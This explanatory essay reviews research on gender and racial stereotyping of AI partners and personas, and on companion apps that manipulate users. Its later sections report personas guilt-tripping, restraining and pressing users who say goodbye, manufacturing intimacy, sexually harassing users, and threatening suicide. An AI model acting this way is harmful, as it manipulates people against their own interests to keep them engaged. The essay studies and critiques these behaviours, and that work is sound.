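Women favoured other women as human partners more than the average rates for each group would predict. The published analysis found no significant effect of this kind for AI partners, although the figures show a difference in the same direction.

Bazazi and colleagues attribute men's lower cooperation with AI to a greater tendency to exploit it. In the preprint's counts, men exploited AI in 24% of rounds and humans in 16%, but women also exploited AI more often, in 18% of rounds compared with 13% for humans. Women still cooperated about equally with both because they distrusted AI less than they distrusted people, so cooperation rates alone would not show that women treated the two differently.

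### Gendered machines since 1997

The idea that people apply gender stereotypes to machines comes from the same research programme as the politeness experiment. In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 participants use computers that spoke in a male or a female voice, with no other sign of gender. They tested three stereotypes and found that participants applied all three to the computers. Because participants knew that the voice came from a computer, the researchers concluded that the tendency to stereotype must be extremely powerful.

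As with politeness, a later attempt to repeat the result was less successful. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou had 85 Americans take lessons from a "TutorBot" that looked like a phone app. A male or female synthetic voice taught them one subject stereotyped as feminine, love and relationships, and one stereotyped as masculine, computers and technology. The voice's accent affected how participants responded, but its gender did not.

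One reason may be that a voice is a less definite gender cue than a written label. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite research in which people sometimes regarded assistants with female voices as neutral, or as something different. In the game by Bazazi and colleagues, the word "female" was on the screen. Participants also saw four gender labels within minutes, so they could easily have guessed that the study was about gender. Both features probably made the effect larger than it would be for someone who uses one assistant and gives its gender little thought.

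Language models can express gender without a label or a voice. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) asked 1,060 American adults to each have five three-minute text conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. They told the model to perform one of seven levels of gender, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and participants then rated their partner on the same scale. The ratings tracked the instructed levels but were less extreme.

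The feminine versions of the models wrote longer replies and used words like "sweetie", while the masculine versions were short and direct. Some participants found the feminine style infantilising and the masculine style rude. Participants also judged gender by subject matter. One talked to a "very feminine" partner that knew a lot about mixed martial arts, thought it sounded "like my husband or brother" and rated it slightly masculine. Gender therefore affects how people perceive current chatbots, but the experiment did not measure whether they treated a feminine chatbot differently.

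### From a label to a talking companion

The label experiment shows how people treat a silent stranger whom they will never meet again and whose interests conflict with theirs. Companion app users talk with the same partner repeatedly, and their interests don't conflict with the partner's.

People cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when they keep the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated 56% of the time with the same partner and 29% of the time when their partners changed. Someone who expects to talk to the same AI persona again has more reason to stay on good terms with it, at least if it remembers their earlier conversations.

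Conversation seems to matter even more. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without conversation, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. With a chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than others did with a human, though the difference was only marginally significant and faded in later games.

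This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally exploit AI when they can, but GPT-5.2 was an unusually dependable partner. It began by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, and when a player defected, it punished them for longer than human partners did. Cooperating with such a partner makes sense even for someone who cares only about money, so the result doesn't show that conversation made participants feel guilty about exploiting an AI. The study also didn't give the AI a gender, so it can't show whether gender stereotypes would persist after a conversation.

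Labels may also matter less in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a program played ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common pot, followed by a single prisoner's dilemma. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but whether the program was labelled human or AI did not. But players received feedback only on the group as a whole, so they had little chance to single out the AI.

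The third difference limits the comparison most, because a companion has nothing that its user could take. It loses no points or sleep by listening to complaints for an hour. Taking comfort from a friend every evening and giving nothing back would be exploitation, but companion apps are made to be used that way. The game is therefore more relevant to AI that acts for somebody else, such as a shopping agent or a self-driving car, than to companions. The expectation that a female partner will be accommodating could still carry over to companions. Members of the public have sexually harassed female-looking chatbots, which suggests that gender matters in conversation too, but harassment is a different behaviour that prisoner's dilemma scores do not measure.

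Bazazi and colleagues warn that people who treat gendered AI unfairly could form habits that carry over to how they treat each other. Their experiment did not test this, because participants never played against a real person afterwards.

### The designer's dilemma

Bazazi and colleagues say that designers who give an AI a human feature such as gender may make people cooperate with it more, but also bring in the prejudices people attach to that feature. They suggest that gender labels could explain why their participants cooperated almost as much with AI as with humans, whereas earlier studies had found a larger gap.

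The study's own data count against that explanation. Subtracting the published results for the eight gendered partners from the preprint's totals leaves the two opening rounds, in which no partner had a gender. Participants cooperated with the plain bot and the plain human equally often, 56% of the time, so the gap between humans and AI was already missing before any gender appeared. Because those rounds always came first and cooperation declined slightly during the experiment, they don't show that gender labels reduced cooperation, but they also give no reason to think that labels increased it.

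The female persona's 15-point advantage still gives designers an incentive to choose it over a male one. National Geographic describes a study in which participants found female voices more benevolent and trusted them more for advice about medication. Amazon has said that customers preferred a female voice when it tested several for Alexa. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2019 estimate that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Each of these choices may be sensible for one product, but the combined result is many obliging machines that sound like women.

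It is hard to make an assistant genderless. *Alexa, Google, Siri* cites research showing that people assign a male or female gender even to ambiguous voices. When Fadaei and colleagues told models to be "neither masculine nor feminine", participants rated them at 2.73 on average, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. A difference that small probably doesn't matter for a text-only assistant. One start-up avoided choosing a gender by representing its shopping assistant as a bear. A companion app that sells girlfriends and boyfriends can't do that, because its users are paying for a companion of a particular gender.

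Developers of such an app can still choose which traits accompany the persona's gender. The models in the experiment by Fadaei and colleagues added pet names and gushing interjections when told only to be feminine, so a developer who wants a female persona without them will have to tell the model explicitly to leave them out. Developers can also test whether a persona gives in more readily to the same unreasonable request when it has a woman's name, and correct it if it does.

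The results with GPT-5.2 suggest that an AI negotiating or sharing a road with people can gain cooperation by saying what it intends to do, keeping its word and stopping cooperation with people who take advantage of it. This appears to work better than choosing a gender for the AI. Stopping cooperation would suit a companion AI badly, since a lonely user who has been selfish for a week may be the one who most needs a kind reply.

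## Racial stereotypes in AI companions

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment with gender labels, the partners cooperated or defected at random, so any stereotyping came from the players. In a companion app, the language model receives the label too. If its instructions describe the persona as a Black woman, the model may write lines that fit a stereotype. The user may also stereotype the persona regardless of what the model writes, and developers can correct only the model's behavior.

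### Personality questionnaires for 300 personas

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested how models respond to a racial label. They told each model that it was a person of a certain income level, race, gender and age, then asked it to rate how well a list of statements described it. Five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands gave 300 personas. Each persona answered two questionnaires three times in each of three small models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and two that anyone can download, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. The prompt included nothing about how people of any race behave, so any difference in answers when only the race changed would come from the model.

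The questionnaires, which psychologists designed for people, measure aggression and submissiveness, two common themes in racial stereotypes. The Buss-Perry Aggression Questionnaire has 29 statements, such as "I have trouble controlling my temper", and gives a score from 29 to 145. The Submissive Behaviour Scale has 16 statements, such as "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to", and gives a score from 16 to 80.

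The table shows how many points higher or lower men of each race scored than White men. A dash means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Persona | Aggression: GPT-5-nano | Aggression: Ministral | Aggression: Qwen | Submissiveness: GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness: Ministral | Submissiveness: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian man | −10.3 | +9.2 | – | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Black man | – | +21.3 | +7.7 | – | +3.4 | – |
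| Hispanic man | – | +24.6 | +9.5 | – | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous man | – | +32.5 | +10.3 | – | +7.2 | +3.3 |

All three models rated Asian men as more submissive than White men, by between a third and three-quarters of a point per statement on a five-point scale. They rated Asian women as more submissive still, but mainly because all three rated women as more submissive than men. The gap between Asian and White women was slightly smaller than the gap between Asian and White men.

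Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher for aggression than White male personas in the two downloadable models, Ministral and Qwen, but not in GPT-5-nano. The gaps were about three times as large in Ministral as in Qwen, mostly because Ministral's White personas scored unusually low. Averaged over gender, income and age, White personas scored 76 in Ministral, 94 in Qwen and 97 in GPT-5-nano, while the three models' scores for Indigenous personas were within five points of one another.

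Some of these differences may reflect a general tendency to agree with statements. Only two of the 45 statements are worded so that agreement lowers the score, so a persona that agrees with almost all of them will score as both aggressive and submissive. In Ministral, men of every other race scored higher than White men on both scales, even though the traits are nearly opposites. Wang and colleagues found the same combination in low-income personas and interpreted it as a sign that the models associate both traits with low status. A tendency to agree explains less well why Asian men in GPT-5-nano scored as more submissive and less aggressive, which matches the stereotype.

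In GPT-5-nano, a low income raised aggression by 13 points compared with a middle income, a larger difference than any between races. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid racial stereotypes but not class or gender stereotypes, though they had no information about its training.

### From questionnaire answers to conversation

The questionnaires provide good evidence that these models associate races with traits. The same racial differences in aggression were significant in all three runs. But individual answers varied a lot, especially in Qwen, where only a third of the variation in aggression scores came from differences between personas.

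These self-ratings are weaker evidence of how a companion would behave. Some of the statements rated, such as "I blush when people stare at me", describe things that cannot happen in a text chat. A companion's replies also depend on the developer's other instructions, on training that makes models warm and obliging, and on what the user writes. A persona could therefore rate itself as hot-tempered but be patient with its user, or give neutral ratings but still speak in stereotypes.

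The study's pilot interviews suggest the differences may be hard to notice in ordinary conversation. Participants first role-played everyday scenes with a chatbot, such as meeting at a party. Race made so little difference that the researchers switched to more provocative questions, including whether the persona would use violence to protect its rights. As with gender, a more direct test would be to make the same unreasonable request of personas that differ only in race.

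### What companion users expected

Wang and colleagues then interviewed 12 American users of AI companions, most of them Black or Asian. Each participant chose a race and gender for a persona and talked to two versions of it, both running on GPT-5-nano. The researchers instructed one version to play the chosen race and bring it up naturally, and the other to have no particular race and not claim one. Participants did not know which version was which.

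The version that played a race made remarks like "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." One participant called this "forced" and another found it disorienting. The great majority of participants preferred the version without a race, and some thought it played their chosen race better. Those participants must have supplied the racial identity themselves, because the model had instructions to avoid one.

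Yet several also wanted the persona's race to affect how it behaved. The woman who had complained of forced racial references also criticized the other version for "not trying to be culturally aligned at all" and asked for something subtler. Another participant expected a Black persona to stand up for itself and was frustrated when it didn't. A third expected Black men to be tough but was pleased when the persona wasn't. The version that kept mentioning its race was following a clumsy instruction, so its unpopularity doesn't show that users would reject a better-written racial persona.

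These expectations are stereotypes, but the participants showed little hostility. They mostly gave companions their own race because they wanted someone familiar, and most had never assigned a race to a companion before the study. One Replika user said he had thought his avatar's appearance was random. Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people may hide prejudice from an interviewer.

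### Shooting at dark and light robots

Psychologists try to get around such concealment by measuring split-second reactions. In the shooter task, participants play a police officer who must decide in under a second whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Both Black and white Americans tend to shoot an armed man more quickly if he is Black, and to hold fire on an unarmed man more quickly if he is white.

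*Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) added pictures of a small humanoid robot, recoloured in dark and light human skin tones, to a task that measured fast reactions to pictures of people. American participants showed the same bias towards the robots as towards the people. Such fast reactions fit the view that social responses to machines are automatic. When asked what race the robots were, only 11% of participants chose "does not apply", according to *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors* (Ackerman, 2018).

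The human pictures may also have created the effect, since participants who had just judged Black and white people may have judged dark and light robots in the same way. They had also rated Black and white Americans beforehand. Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, left out such reminders of race and found that a robot's colour made no significant difference to how people judged its emotions, although recognising an emotion is a different task from spotting a threat.

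Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, therefore repeated the shooter task without human pictures and asked about race only at the end. The 106 participants still took about 6 milliseconds (1%) longer to spare an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one, but they shot armed robots of both colours equally fast. Colour did not affect how often they made mistakes.

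In a second experiment, with 312 people, the team added a brown robot and two other robot models, and reported that the bias had disappeared. That conclusion is too strong, because the overall result only narrowly missed statistical significance and, according to a footnote, participants were still slower to spare the dark version of one robot, the Robosapien. The experiment also had no group that saw only dark and light robots, so the brown robot may not explain the change. If it does, people treat robots differently from humans in this respect, because the bias against Black men persists when the task includes Latino and Asian men.

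Later studies of robots also disagree. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a 2026 study in which more than 1,000 Americans chose robots for jobs. The robots differed only in colour, and about half of the participants chose silver or teal. Those who chose a skin tone tended to follow stereotypes, and participants who had seen a human worker in the scene were nearly six times as likely to pick a robot of matching colour. These participants may have thought that matching was the task. A 2022 study by Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban found that a humanoid robot's skin tone had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot instead.

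Unlike someone glancing at an armed robot, a companion's user has often chosen the persona's race and may talk to it for months, so prejudice would more likely appear as an expectation of deference, or as abuse. Addison and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that comes closer to this, in which people commenting on very humanlike robots dehumanised those that looked Black or Asian more often than those that looked white.

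### Tay and Liv

Users can also express racism in conversations with a chatbot without directing it at the chatbot. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a young American woman, on Twitter. Within hours it was repeating what users wrote and then producing racially charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft apologised and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to provoke such replies. Coordination suggests that these users were playing a hostile game for an audience more than reacting to Tay itself.

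A user of a companion app could do something similar in private, because a sycophantic model may agree with racist remarks and may bring them up again in later chats from stored notes. One of the 12 interviewees hoped that an AI would not simply go along with a racist user, because that might make the user more biased.

Liv's persona itself caused the offence. Liv was one of 28 AI characters Meta launched in 2023, and its profile described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The characters attracted little interest until December 2024, when users went looking for them after a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as human ones do.

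Karen Attiah, a Black columnist, published her conversation with Liv in The Washington Post as *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025). Liv described its mother as white, with Irish and Polish ancestry. Moments later, when Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah called the performance "digital blackface", a term for non-Black people's use of Black speech, images and stereotypes.

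Attiah also asked about the white side of the family, and the model answered with corned beef on St Patrick's Day and Polish dumplings. It reduced both heritages to holidays and food, though only the fried chicken comes from an old racist caricature. She had asked about heritage directly, which made such lists more likely.

Liv told another user that it had grown up in an Italian American home. When Attiah challenged it, Liv claimed that its makers had given it tools for guessing users' backgrounds, treated white as a "neutral" identity and included no Black people. Attiah did not accept these claims as fact, yet she concluded from them that Meta had designed Liv for white audiences. A language model generally can't look up who built it, and it tends to follow the lead of a user's questions. Meta may have left Liv's family history blank, and the model would then have invented a new one in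 each chat.

Meta removed the characters on 3 January 2025, as the outcry grew. Its spokesperson said a bug had stopped people from blocking them, according to Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025). In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah raised a concern more relevant to companions. Liv had told her its existence "perpetuates harm", and she worried about someone struggling with a Black or queer identity who became attached to a persona that talked this way.

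### Identical or varied personas

A developer who offers racial personas can make them all behave the same way or let their behaviour vary with race. Identical behaviour would prevent an Asian persona from being more submissive than a White one. Several interviewees also pointed out that race predicts little about an individual, which supports this choice. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred a model that used standard English, and some called the models that imitated their speech "a mockery".

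However, personas that all share a model's default manner are likely to reflect whichever group dominates its training text. Wang and colleagues call this erasure, because it leaves out everyone else's experiences and ways of speaking. One Asian interviewee said he would want comfort from an Asian father figure after an upsetting day. A persona that differed from the others only in name would not give him that.

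Varied behaviour across personas could help users who want an outsider's view of a problem. But a model learns about a group from what people have written about it, including stereotypes, so it may produce another stereotyped persona like Liv. Users may also treat the persona as a spokesperson for the group. Wang and colleagues recommend telling users that a persona does not represent a community and that any childhood memories it describes are fictional.

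Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by letting race affect what a persona knows but not its temperament. The Asian father figure may need to know certain foods, holidays and family customs, but he doesn't need to give in more easily during an argument. Someone who wants an assertive Black companion can ask for assertiveness directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from race. A detailed personal history would probably help too, because it gives the model more specific information than a racial label.

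Some users will still ask for the stereotype. Allowing it can be defended on the grounds that the conversation is private and the character fictional, but it may reinforce a demeaning view of people who have no say in it. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a user's satisfaction doesn't by itself show that a portrayal is acceptable. Developers should at least check that users don't get stereotypes they never asked for, and check again whenever they change the underlying model. For example, replacing GPT-5-nano with Ministral could leave White personas much calmer than Black ones, even if their descriptions stayed the same.

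## Companion apps that keep users from leaving

Users can lose time and money to a companion app, whereas the AIs that people exploited in the prisoner's dilemma lost nothing they could have used. Companies that run these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or virtual gifts, and usually earn more the longer people stay, so their interests may conflict with a user's when the user wants to leave.

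De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 common parting phrases. They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. In the longest conversations, the share was over half. A user who says goodbye instead of closing the app gives the chatbot one more chance to reply.

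### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers then collected replies to 1,200 goodbyes, 200 on each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's half of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a scripted line such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract uses that word for the farewells. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

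On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one of six manipulative tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
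|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the persona | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The persona carries on as before | 3% |

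The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Some of these tactics are more serious than others. A host might say "You're leaving already?" to a dinner guest out of politeness, and the audit includes no human comparison, so it's unclear how often friends say such things. Restraint is more alarming, since the persona in this example also grabbed the user's arm in the story. Restraint appeared after about 5% of goodbyes on the five apps.

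The audit doesn't show who was responsible for the tactics either. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, which other users may have written. Someone who chooses to chat with a possessive character may expect it to object when they leave.

### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Participants then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

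| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the persona | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's best-known result, that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. Some of that effect may come from the form of the reply, since the neutral farewell needed no answer, whereas participants had to write back to hear Jessie's "one more thing". A neutral farewell that ended with a harmless question would have been a fairer comparison. Participants also said goodbye because they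 were instructed to, so some may have been happy to keep talking.

Users seemed to stay out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so this tactic doesn't need an existing bond.

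Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that their protests were short. One participant answered Jessie's plea not to leave with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt explained none of the effect, though it may matter more in longer relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the persona if they were no longer there, and then found it hard to face.

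Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant replied politely. One participant whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Politeness often makes people slow to leave human conversations, and it seems to have a similar effect with a chatbot. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it's unclear whether the effect is as strong.

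The hint about one more thing is the tactic most likely to appeal to a company, because it kept people longest and didn't make readers any keener to abandon the app, whereas guilt and restraint made them much keener. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest something slightly different, since readers did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't hold it against the app. Noticing the manipulation may still offer some protection. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research, curiosity has less effect on people who think someone is trying to manipulate them.

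### Sixteen romantic relationships

A 15-minute chat with Jessie is weak evidence about a relationship that has lasted a year. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who were 18 to 25 when they began a romance with an AI. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 had used general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, rather than companion apps.

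Chen and Hiniker use the term "manufactured intimacy" for a group of behaviours in which AI personas pushed the relationship forward, agreed with almost everything the user said and claimed to live in the user's world. One woman's romance began when an AI thanked "my human partner" at the end of an essay. Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant and later said it had eaten there with colleagues. She knew this was made up but still felt less lonely.

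Personas also fostered co-dependency by asking for care and presenting themselves as always available. One companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation shifted from his tiredness to the fears it expressed.

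The third group, violated boundaries, includes unwanted sexual advances, jealousy and invented quarrels. In the most extreme case, a 21-year-old woman dated a Character.AI persona that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later it called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't real, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

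Sixteen interviews can show that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers approached some participants because they had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Ten of the relationships were ongoing, which could mean the companions were hard to leave or that people liked them. One man had wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back because its personas seemed so lifelike. He also said its help with his mental health was worth the $40 he paid.

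### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

A "deceptive pattern", or "dark pattern", is an interface that pushes people into choices against their own interests, such as a countdown timer that hurries them into buying something. Chen and Hiniker call the behaviours they found "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The idea is older than chatbots. A button labelled "No, I like paying full price" also uses shame to discourage people from declining an offer.

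In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Hiniker, Chen and colleagues list seven patterns: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, asking for their care, validating them excessively, and making them doubt their own judgement. Their evidence includes the interviews, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.AI. In one example, a romantic persona told a user worried about missing a 9 o'clock curfew that "just a few more minutes won't hurt".

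Whether a behaviour fits the definition depends on whose interests it serves, which is clearest when the user pays. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her in anger during arguments, and her attempts to win him back quickly used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. For most of the other types, Hiniker and colleagues explain how a company could make money from the behaviour but give no evidence that one does. They also include a Character.AI persona that advised someone to stop taking prescribed medication. That advice is dangerous, but it is hard to see how the company would profit from it.

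### Harassment and abuse by Replika

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. The researchers read 2,000 of them and used GPT-4o to classify the rest. Replika's behaviour was harmful in 29.3% of all the excerpts, but in only 23% of those the researchers read, so GPT-4o may have labelled too many as harmful. The study also covers only excerpts that users chose to post.

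| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing a sexual advance after the user objects |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing the user's feelings, or "cheating" on them |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Saying that the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging a user who mentions suicide |
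| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claiming to have spied on someone |

Few of the excerpts show attempts to hold on to users. Zhang and colleagues classified 639 as control and 365 as manipulation, together less than 3% of the whole collection. In one case of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" Disregard for the user's feelings was more common, with 1,358 excerpts. When one user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Such a reply is more likely to drive a user away, so disregard, which accounts for about half of the relational transgressions, looks more like incompetence than a strategy for keeping people.

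The most common form of harassment was sexual. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined it through reviews of Replika on Google's app store. From 154,315 reviews, the researchers selected 35,105 negative ones of suitable length. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, and two people confirmed 800. Such complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews, but many users who felt harassed may have left the app without writing a review.

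In 22% of the 800 reviews, users said Replika persisted after they had objected. Another 13% said it sent them unwanted sexual photos or asked them for pictures. About 11% described safeguards that failed. Replika still made advances after users typed "stop", voted down the messages or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother". Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

Reviewers reported disgust, anger and sometimes panic attacks, reactions that also follow harassment by people. Short reviews can't show how long the distress lasted or confirm what Replika wrote, but the complaints about payment are unusually specific. In 12% of the reviews, users described advances that led to a subscription offer. Some received a blurred sexual picture they had to pay to see. After exchanging just six messages with one user, the persona said it missed them and offered such a picture.

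### How far this resembles coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person, usually a partner, dominates another through isolation, monitoring, humiliation and threats. Some users have noticed similar behaviour in companion apps. After the experiment with Jessie, one participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left her.

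The persona from the book fits much of the definition. He insulted his user, tried to decide what she wore and threatened suicide when she wanted to leave. When she told him to stop making sexual remarks, he apologised and then began again. Another woman's companion reacted so jealously to her human boyfriend that she started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". People with controlling partners also change what they say to avoid a jealous reaction. While she was visiting her boyfriend, the companion sent messages asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me".

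The largest difference is in power. A controlling partner may follow someone, hit them or take their wages, and may share a home and children with them. A persona can do none of this, and its user can close the app or ask for a different reply, although that is not always easy. One user told Hiniker and colleagues that she sometimes regenerated her companion's pleas not to abandon her, but felt bad, as though she had ignored what it said. A persona also cannot carry out a suicide threat, as a partner might, though the threat can still be frightening to read.

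A persona also has no motive of its own, whereas a controlling partner wants obedience and may adapt their methods over years to get it. A language model writes one reply at a time, and a persona that is jealous one evening may be generous the next. The company's motive is money, and it gains nothing from deciding what a customer wears. Namvarpour and colleagues point to two further differences: a model can harass thousands of people at once, and it is less clear whom to hold responsible.

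The lack of a motive affects who is to blame more than how the user feels. But most of the behaviour in these studies is too mild or too isolated to count as coercive control. One clingy reply to a goodbye after four messages isn't a pattern of domination. Nor is one unwanted advance, though it can still be harassment. The comparison with coercive control fits a few long relationships, and nobody has yet measured whether their effects on users are as severe or last as long as those of a controlling human partner.

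### Business design, imitation or users' own prompting

De Freitas and colleagues do not know how the manipulative farewells came about. Developers may have asked for them in a persona's instructions, or the model may have learned them in training without the developers noticing. The likely cause seems to vary with the behaviour.

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, emphasise the profit motive. They build on "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for hopes that end up harming the people who hold them. In what they call the "engagement–wellbeing paradox", a lonely person hopes that a companion will meet their need for closeness, but the company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They accept that a company must also offer something users value, so its interests and those of its users partly overlap. Their argument explains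 why a company might manipulate users, but it can't show that a particular company has done so.

The farewell audit only weakly supports this account. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation and Chai had the lowest of the five. Flourish's lack of manipulation fits the account, but the app's different purpose may explain it just as well.

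Replika's blurred pictures are much stronger evidence. A language model might flirt without anyone having planned it, but it can't create a working paywall, so people at the company must have built one. Complaints of harassment also rose and fell with the product's features. They surged around September 2022, when personas became able to send selfies, peaked that December, when male personas could send erotic ones too, and fell after Luka restricted sexual content. Namvarpour and colleagues found Replika advertisements from summer 2024 that again promoted flirting and provocative selfies.

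Imitation better explains behaviour that earns the company nothing, such as the suicide threat, which drove a customer away. Novels, scripts and online stories are full of jealous lovers, and a model trained on them can produce a jealous reply when a scene seems to call for one. Imitation would also explain why assistants such as ChatGPT show some of the same behaviour as companion apps. Muldoon and Parke left these assistants out of their analysis because the companies that make them have markedly different financial incentives.

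Users sometimes ask for the behaviour. Members of Replika's Reddit community gave their personas imaginary knives and guns to see what the personas would do, and some participants in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted sexual content. But user prompting can't explain why a persona set to "brother" flirts, or why a persona clings to a stranger after four casual messages.

Other users' preferences might explain Replika's sexual advances. Kuyda, Luka's founder, wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 Replika was running on the company's own version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which it had adjusted using user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that most Replika users are young men, who are more likely than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If they rewarded sexual replies, the model could have learned to make advances to everyone.

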